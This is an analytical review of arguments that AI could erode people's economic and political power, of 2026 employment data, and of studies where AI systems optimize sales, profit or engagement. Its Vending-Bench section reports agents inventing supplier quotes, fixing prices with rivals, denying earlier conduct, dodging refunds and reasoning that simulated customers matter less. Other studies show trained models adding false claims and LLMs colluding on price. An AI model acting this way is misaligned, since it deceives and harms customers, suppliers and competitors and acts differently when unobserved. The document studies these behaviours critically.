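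Another premise is that where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively. This resembles Christiano's account and is plausible for the same reasons. The amount of harm it implies depends on how many such rewards exist, which nobody has measured.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that problems in one system spread to others. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying against rules that would protect them. A government that still answers to voters can respond by taxing the company and distributing the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this only moves the problem, because people who live on government payments depend on a government that no longer depends on them for taxes.

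They conclude that people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, perhaps to the point of extinction. In their milder version, people live comfortably but control a shrinking part of the economy. This requires little more than a fall in people's share of income and decisions. For people to go without necessities, wages would have to fall below the cost of living, and property and government support would have to fail as well. The paper says this could plausibly happen but doesn't estimate how likely it is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, points out that they explicitly or implicitly assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

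### The intelligence curse and the resource curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies invest in people because people bring in taxes and profits or could remove them from power. If AI replaced workers, investing in people would no longer bring a financial return. Governments funded by AI revenue would have as little reason to build schools as governments funded by oil.

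Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil-rich governments have a reason to develop other industries because oil runs out, and they still need people as officials and soldiers. AI doesn't run out, and it could eventually do those jobs too. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, and a large rise in that share would be a warning sign.

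Evidence from resource-rich countries suggests that revenue is only part of the explanation. Norway reportedly gets about 30 percent of its government revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo about a third from mining. Yet Norway is one of the world's richest and happiest countries, while nearly three-quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a closer comparison. Eibl and Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, report that both countries had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person from 1995 to 2014, and that each had kept a single autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers share the wealth when they face a credible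 threat of revolt.

Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy with an effective, honest civil service for decades before it found oil.

Even the average pattern is hard to interpret, because weak governments can cause dependence on resources as well as result from it. Suppose a country earns 30 from oil and 70 from everything else. If a war destroys 60 of that 70, oil's share of income rises from 30 to 75 percent. The war has made the country both poorer and more dependent on oil.

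The analogy suggests that revenue that doesn't depend on citizens makes it easier for a government to neglect them, but whether it does so depends on what else restrains it. Countries that are already democratic when AI arrives would have the same advantage as Norway. But oil couldn't replace most Norwegian workers, or the police. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that AI surveillance and drones could remove the threat of revolt, which would make Oman's experience a poor guide.

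### Replies that rest on labor

Economists often answer fears about automation with *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in a day a unit of computation can write 10 reports or cook 5 meals, and a person can write 1 report or cook 2 meals. Using computation to cook 2 meals means giving up 4 reports, while a person who cooks them gives up only 1. The person should therefore cook, as long as computation is scarce.

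A person who saves the economy 0.4 units of computation a day can't earn more than the price of 0.4 units. If a unit rents for 250 a day, the person can earn at most 100. If it rents for 12.50, the person can earn at most 5. Comparative advantage means there will be something worth paying a person to do, but it doesn't guarantee that the pay will cover the person's living costs.

Trade does not always leave some essential work entirely to people. Restrepo points out that a large enough trading partner produces both goods and sets their relative price. AI in effect becomes such a partner as computation grows.

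A different reply is that some tasks will remain bottlenecks that only people can clear. As long as this is true, it protects people very well, as the rising wages in the first half of the task example show. The reply fails if machines learn these tasks, and the tasks offer little protection to people who lack the skills for them. Restrepo also suggests that people may keep doing a lot of work because automating it isn't the best use of computation. They would keep their jobs, but their wages would stay below the cost of automating the work.

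People may also want a person to provide some services. Restrepo doubts that this sets a firm limit on automation, because an AI therapist's superhuman knowledge and endless patience might make up for the lack of a human touch. That seems right for medical treatment, but less so for a live concert, where the audience may want a human singer no matter what a machine can do.

How much workers earn from this demand depends on customers' incomes and the share they spend on human services. Suppose the owners of machines have a total income of 1,000 and spend a tenth of it on human services, and ten workers spend a tenth of their wages on each other's services. Wages then total about 111, or 11 per worker, which is below an upkeep of 20. If the owners' income grew tenfold and these shares stayed the same, each worker would earn about 111. But if the owners spent only a hundredth of that larger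 income on human services, and the workers spent the same share of their wages, each worker would earn about 10.

As machine-made goods become plentiful, people will spend a growing share of their income on human services if the two are complements in value (σ below 1), and a shrinking share if they are substitutes (σ above 1). Drago and Laine object that parents may still want human teachers, but nobody will have an incentive to pay for schools. This objection is fair for parents who live on wages, but too strong for parents who have another source of income.

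### Replies that rest on law

People can also share in AI's output as owners. In the example with land, the worker with a plot became rich when wages fell to 5. Ownership protects people even if they don't work, but it depends on courts enforcing property rights, and it doesn't help people who own nothing when their wages fall.

Governments could spread ownership more widely. Restrepo suggests paying a universal income, or treating computation as a public resource and sharing the returns. Norway's oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, according to Drago and Laine. At a return of 3 percent a year, that would give each citizen about $25 a day.

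Businesses need customers, but this gives ordinary people limited protection because the customers can be other businesses or the wealthy. AI companies can buy energy from power companies that buy AI services in return, and wealthy owners can spend money on their own projects. People who lose their wages can remain customers only if they have income from property or the government, so the argument that businesses need customers adds little to the argument about ownership.

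Voting gives people a way to change who owns and receives what. Retired people no longer earn wages, yet democratic governments spend heavily on their pensions and health care, partly because they vote. The comparison with people whose labour AI replaces isn't perfect, since workers support pensions partly because they expect to retire. Still, this spending is evidence against the idea that governments help only people who produce something.

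The hardest question for these replies is what makes a government obey the law. Today, people collect the taxes, staff the courts and serve in the army, and they can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove this check by doing those jobs. Property and voting rights would still exist in law, but a government could ignore them at less risk. So although the legal replies don't depend on people being useful to employers, they may depend on people being useful to the state. One way to keep the state dependent on people would be to keep them in the police, courts and army even after AI could do the work more cheaply.

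### Employment in late 2026

The data on jobs so far concern partial replacement, mostly in office work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analyzed the payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month, up to June 2026, and found no sign of widespread job losses from AI. From November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, employment rose by about 6 percent in the sample and about 4 percent in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

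Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the rest (0.89/1.10 is about 0.81). The gap had been 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

The gap came from less hiring, not from more people leaving or losing their jobs. The declines were concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers, in jobs where people mostly use it to help with their own work. This fits the idea that AI replaces knowledge people can learn from textbooks but complements knowledge they gain through practice.

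Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that their findings describe changes in jobs and do not estimate what AI caused. Some differences between exposed and other jobs began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. The most exposed fifth of jobs has an estimated shortfall of 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. This shortfall drops to 9 points when they compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, with a 95 percent interval from a loss of about 20 points to a gain of 1. The drop could mean that something else has hurt jobs for graduates, or that AI affects young workers mainly through those jobs.

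*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) similarly finds that unemployment in the United States has risen more in occupations exposed to AI, especially among the young, because people are taking longer to find new jobs. SIEPR, a policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain.

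Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, find no such effect. They reasoned that summer 2026 might be the first time AI use was widespread enough to affect new graduates looking for work. But graduates' unemployment didn't spike compared with earlier summers, and it didn't rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they also counted people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed. Both this result and the payroll study could be right if some graduates took jobs in less exposed occupations.

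Canadian figures are harder to reconcile with a large effect of AI on hiring. A Statistics Canada study, described in HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, compared hiring rates for people aged 15 to 29 before November 2022 and before August 2026. The rate fell from 4 to 3.3 percent in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 percent in jobs that AI could more easily replace. Something other than AI must have reduced hiring in the low-exposure jobs, and it may also explain part of the decline in the more exposed ones.

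Layoffs attributed to AI are still small compared with the whole economy. According to People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023*, Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 in the United States from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. American employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026, and unemployment fell to 4.1 percent, according to official figures quoted in PJ Media's *AI Spending and Hiring Are Driving the Economy* (2026). But layoff counts don't include people whom firms never hired, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find the effect in reduced hiring.

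Slower hiring could also have temporary causes, and needn't mean that AI has already replaced anyone. A New York Times article reprinted in UDN's *AI搶工作？* suggests that firms may be waiting to see what AI can do before they hire, or cutting other costs to pay for AI.

Hiring fewer beginners could matter later even if total employment holds up. *Three Essays on Artificial Intelligence and Work in the U.S* (2026) describes hospitals where AI now does the simpler medical coding (turning patients' records into standard codes), the work new coders have traditionally learned from. A hospital that will need experts in ten years has a reason to train beginners now, unless it expects AI to do the experts' work by then. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this expectation can speed up replacement, because firms that stop training people will have fewer skilled people to choose from when they decide whether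 to use AI.

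## AI systems set to raise sales, engagement and output

Employment figures don't show how AI systems treat customers, suppliers and colleagues when told to raise a measure such as sales, but researchers have started to observe this directly. Much of their evidence comes from simulations, where no real customer loses money or comes back to complain, so that evidence deserves less weight than evidence from products people use.

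### Messages trained to win

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, statements for election candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two competing messages. Another language model played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose the message they preferred. El and Zou trained the models on the winning messages and, in one version, also on the audience's comments.

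They then had each trained model compete against its untrained version, and used another language model to check the messages for false or misleading claims. The table shows the results for the version with comments.

| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained version | False or misleading messages, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9%, 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
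| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7%, 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7%, 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8%, 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six rows, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone, and one post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78. But Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so honesty didn't always decline when the measure left it out.

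The paper's abstract makes the trade-off in sales look worse than it was. It pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 percent raised deceptive marketing by 5.7 percent. The 14 percent is also a relative increase. The share of pitches that were misleading rose from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, or about 3 more pitches in 1,024.

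The extra misleading pitches are too few to explain much of Llama's success. Even if each one turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would account for only about a twentieth of the gain in contests won. Unless the checker missed a lot of deception, Llama mostly won by writing more appealing pitches, and a seller could probably remove the false claims without giving up much of the gain. Qwen's social media posts are more worrying because, by the same calculation, extra false claims could account for up to two-fifths of the gain.

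Training also made the pitches more persuasive to real people, who chose the trained Llama's pitch over the untrained model's in 56 percent of 925 comparisons. But neither the simulated buyers nor the real ones received a product, so they could not return the watch case or warn other customers about it, and the seller's reputation was not at risk.

### A year of running a vending machine

Problems have more time to develop in Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which an AI agent runs a vending machine business. The agent orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers. The main finding of the original paper, *Vending-Bench* (2025), was that agents' performance often got worse over long runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which covers a simulated year and averages results over five runs. The score is the final bank balance, and the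 instructions tell the agent to do whatever it takes to maximize it. In a competitive version, the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other.

TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, earned far more than its rivals and avoided paying refunds to customers. Inc. reports that the model invented competing quotes to get a better price from a supplier. It also wrote to a rival proposing that they all charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. Futurism adds that the model steered competitors toward expensive suppliers and months later denied it.

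Later models behaved differently from one another. The table combines Andon Labs' own posts with news reports.

| Model | Conduct | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Joined some price cartels, but Andon Labs found no deception | Much worse than earlier Opus models alone, and behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the Arena |
| Claude Fable 5 | Started price cartels and lied to a supplier | Worse than Opus 4.7 alone, and behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena |
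| GPT-5.5 | Never accepted an invitation to fix prices in the runs with Fable 5 | Ahead of Fable 5 in the Arena |
| Claude Opus 5 | Invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints | Best average alone ($11,182), but second of three in an Arena round |

We can't tell how much cheating added to the balances of the models that did well in this simulation, because the comparison covers few models and they also differ in skill. Opus 4.8 was better behaved and made less money, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* attributes its poor results to mistakes such as falling for scam suppliers, which an honest model could avoid. Fable 5 cheated and still lost to GPT-5.5.

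The differences in conduct are also uncertain. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten.

Another reason for caution is that a model that recognizes a simulation may treat real customers better. Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". But it also called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later in the same run it considered a price-fixing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone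 could detect an action, rather than on how much harm it would do. If so, the model would be most likely to harm the attributes that are hardest to observe.

AI systems have also run real vending machines. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. *Project Vend* (Willison, 2025) quotes its instructions, which were to generate profits by stocking popular products. Anthropic reports that the business had a rough start but did significantly better in a second phase, after changes to the setup. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven real machines with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales, and was monitoring them for misbehavior such as scamming customers (Andon Labs, *Safety Report August 2025*, 2025). Sales averaged roughly $28 per user, so a system had little to gain by cheating.

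### High prices without an agreement

The vending machine agents discussed prices in emails that an investigator could find. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether prices would rise without such messages. It simulated a market in which two firms each used a language model to set their price in each of 300 rounds. Each model had instructions to maximize its firm's long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating. The models could see past prices but couldn't communicate in any other way.

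The experiment uses a known formula for demand, so we can calculate the amounts at stake. In the table, each unit costs 1 to make. The buyers' gain is the most they would have paid minus what they actually paid.

| | If firms compete in a single round | If one monopolist sets both prices |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.47 | 1.92 |
| Units sold by each firm | 47 | 36 |
| Profit of each firm | 22 | 34 |
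| Gain of all buyers | 72 | 33 |

Raising the price from the competitive to the monopoly level would earn the two firms 23 more in profit and cost buyers 39. When GPT-4 set the prices, they consistently settled above the competitive level. Total profit came close to the monopoly level when the instructions stressed long-run profit a second time. When the instructions instead included a statement that a lower price usually sells more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

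The prospect of retaliation was part of the cause. Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the simulations and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model then set substantially higher prices. A firm that cared only about the current round would have no reason to worry about a price war, so this is another case where looking further ahead can hurt customers.

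In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models that chose how much of several goods to produce divided the market between them. The August 2026 version of Fish and colleagues' paper reports that their findings also hold for GPT-5.2.

Evidence from real markets is much less direct. Fish and colleagues note that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI pricing tools. They also cite a 2026 study by Adams and colleagues in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. But AI pricing may not have caused the difference, because firms already gaining market power may have more reason to adopt it.

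### Tweets that people engage with

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking algorithm, which millions of people were using (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). The algorithm predicted which tweets a user would reply to, share or linger over, and showed those first. The researchers recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Each user then rated these tweets in random order.

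The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the most recent tweets, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents, or toward the reader's own side | +0.24 |
| How readers felt about their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Readers' own happiness | +0.12 |
| Whether readers wanted to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
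| Whether readers wanted to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. Readers liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall, but they liked its political selection clearly less. Someone who looked only at the overall rating would conclude that engagement and satisfaction rose together, and would miss that satisfaction fell for politics.

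Milli and colleagues also simulated ranking the same tweets by whether each user wanted to see more like them. This reduced anger and partisanship, but mostly by removing tweets from the user's political opponents. The share of tweets that were hostile toward those opponents stayed about the same. Optimizing for what users say they want may therefore help them without helping the people the tweets attack. However, the simulation had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, and a platform with more tweets might find political ones that are both civil and wanted.

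The study also measured only immediate reactions. Milli and colleagues point out that an experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of the platforms' ranking algorithms on political polarization after up to three months. But that experiment couldn't detect whether the algorithms had changed what people post.

### Faster help for customers

The best-known case of joint gain is *Generative AI at Work*, a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of an AI assistant for customer support workers. The employer introduced the assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with those who didn't yet. They found that workers with the assistant resolved about 14 percent more problems per hour, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) reports that the study covered 5,179 workers,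 that customers' sentiment improved, and that fewer workers left their jobs. New and less skilled workers benefited most, while the most skilled gained little.

A rise of 14 percent means that a 30-minute problem now takes about 26 minutes. Workers could also save four minutes by rushing customers off the line, but that would be unlikely to improve customer sentiment, so the assistant probably saved time by helping workers find good answers. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes the study's evidence as consistent with an assistant that spreads the practices of more capable workers. If those workers are quick and polite, someone who learns from them is likely to pick up both qualities. El and Zou's training lacked this protection because it kept whatever the audience chose.

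People made the final decisions in the customer support study, so it is better evidence about AI that helps workers than about AI that pursues a target on its own. The result also may not hold for every kind of support. *Generative AI in Action* reports a field experiment at Alibaba in which AI improved workers' interactions with customers but not how well customers' problems were resolved. The AI also disrupted the work of the top performers. A company that judged this tool only by how pleasant the conversations were would overestimate how much it helped customers.

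### Twice as many pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the software, which colleagues usually review before merging it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened, using the company's records on 802 developers.

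Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. Part of this increase happened across the whole company, so it may not be due to each developer's own use of AI. After allowing for that part, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised a developer's output by about 50%. Developers chose when to start using AI, so even this estimate is uncertain.

The developers don't seem to have reached the target by gaming it. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, whereas the easiest trick, splitting work into smaller pieces, would have made it shrink. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase in output. Output barely changed when the company announced the target, but rose as each developer used AI more. These figures don't measure how useful the additional code was.

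The clearest harm was to review. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The table applies the published shares to an initial 100 pull requests, so its figures are approximate.

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
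| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests, but the share they commented on fell by almost half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month. Automated reviewers covered much of the rest, as the share of pull requests they checked rose from 19 to 84 percent. But the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, and the company's measure didn't include any of these changes.

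It isn't clear that the software got worse. Developers reversed no larger a share of their changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Pull requests that fixed bugs grew faster than those that added features (2.6 times versus 2.1), but He and colleagues can't tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new code. Counting reversals also misses slower damage. If fewer people read the code, fewer will understand it when something breaks, and whoever maintains it later will have a harder job.

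The company also paid for the gain. Its monthly spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, or about $19 per pull request by the end. He and his colleagues consider the company an unusually favorable setting because it did not limit developers' use of these tools.

### Who bears the loss

The cases so far don't fit the pattern Jensen's principle suggests, in which an optimizer looks after the parties its measure depends on and may harm everyone else.

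| Case | Setting | Who lost, or may have lost | Does the measure depend on them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | Simulation | Buyers | Yes |
| Vending machines | Simulation | Suppliers, customers and rivals | Yes, except for rivals |
| Pricing by language models | Simulation | Buyers | Yes |
| Twitter's ranking | Deployment | Readers of political tweets, and people the tweets attacked | Only on readers |
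| Pull requests | Deployment | Reviewers, and perhaps future maintainers | Partly |
| Customer support assistants | Deployment | Top performers at Alibaba | Yes |

Most of the people harmed were customers, suppliers or staff. The measure depended on them, but harming them didn't lower it, at least not soon enough to matter. The buyer of the watch case couldn't check the claim before choosing. Buyers who faced two expensive sellers could see the price but had no cheaper seller to go to. Twitter's readers kept reading, and the company could merge code that no person had reviewed.

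Customer support differs because a customer who gets a bad answer can affect the measure during the same conversation. That customer is likely to ask again, which takes up the worker's time. This explanation fits the cases, but nobody has tested it by giving the same AI system the same target with and without customers who can respond.

The table probably also understates harm to outsiders, because most of the researchers studied the people taking part. Milli and colleagues asked readers how they felt but didn't ask the people the tweets attacked. El and Zou counted false claims about candidates but didn't study how a country would be affected if its voters believed them.

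All the clearest misconduct occurred in simulations. This may be because laws, complaints and repeat customers restrain AI systems in real businesses, or because deployed systems had less freedom. The deployed systems with measured results ranked tweets, suggested answers or wrote code for people to merge, and none of them ran a business alone.

### Which cases get published

We can't estimate how common these harms are by counting published cases. Suppose 100 companies each use an AI system to raise sales, and 10 of the systems deceive customers. If researchers and journalists report half of the deceptive systems but only one in thirty of the others, the public will hear about five deceptive systems and three others, so most systems will seem deceptive even though only a tenth are.

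Coverage of Vending-Bench shows some signs of this bias. Andon Labs reported that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models, but the articles in TechRadar, Inc., Futurism and TechRepublic (*Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*) are about models that cheated. GPT-5.5 refused to fix prices, but the post that reports this has a title about Fable 5's misbehavior. TechFeed summarizes a report with a headline saying that Opus 5 "colluded with rival AI agents to win", although Opus 5 finished second to GPT-5.6 Sol in the competitive round it describes.

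Other pressures can make harm look less common than it is. Companies have more reason to publish successful deployments than failed ones, and they control most of the data. Successful deception may also go unreported because customers don't notice it. If customers discover only 2 of 10 deceptive systems, even a complete count of known cases will be five times too low.

Some of the studies are less open to these biases than others. Milli and colleagues registered their outcomes and analysis plan before collecting data, and reported results that went against their expectations, such as readers feeling angrier as well as happier. The software company gave He and colleagues its data but took no part in the analysis or writing. But a company that expects embarrassing results is less likely to give researchers access, so careful studies of willing companies may still miss the worst cases.
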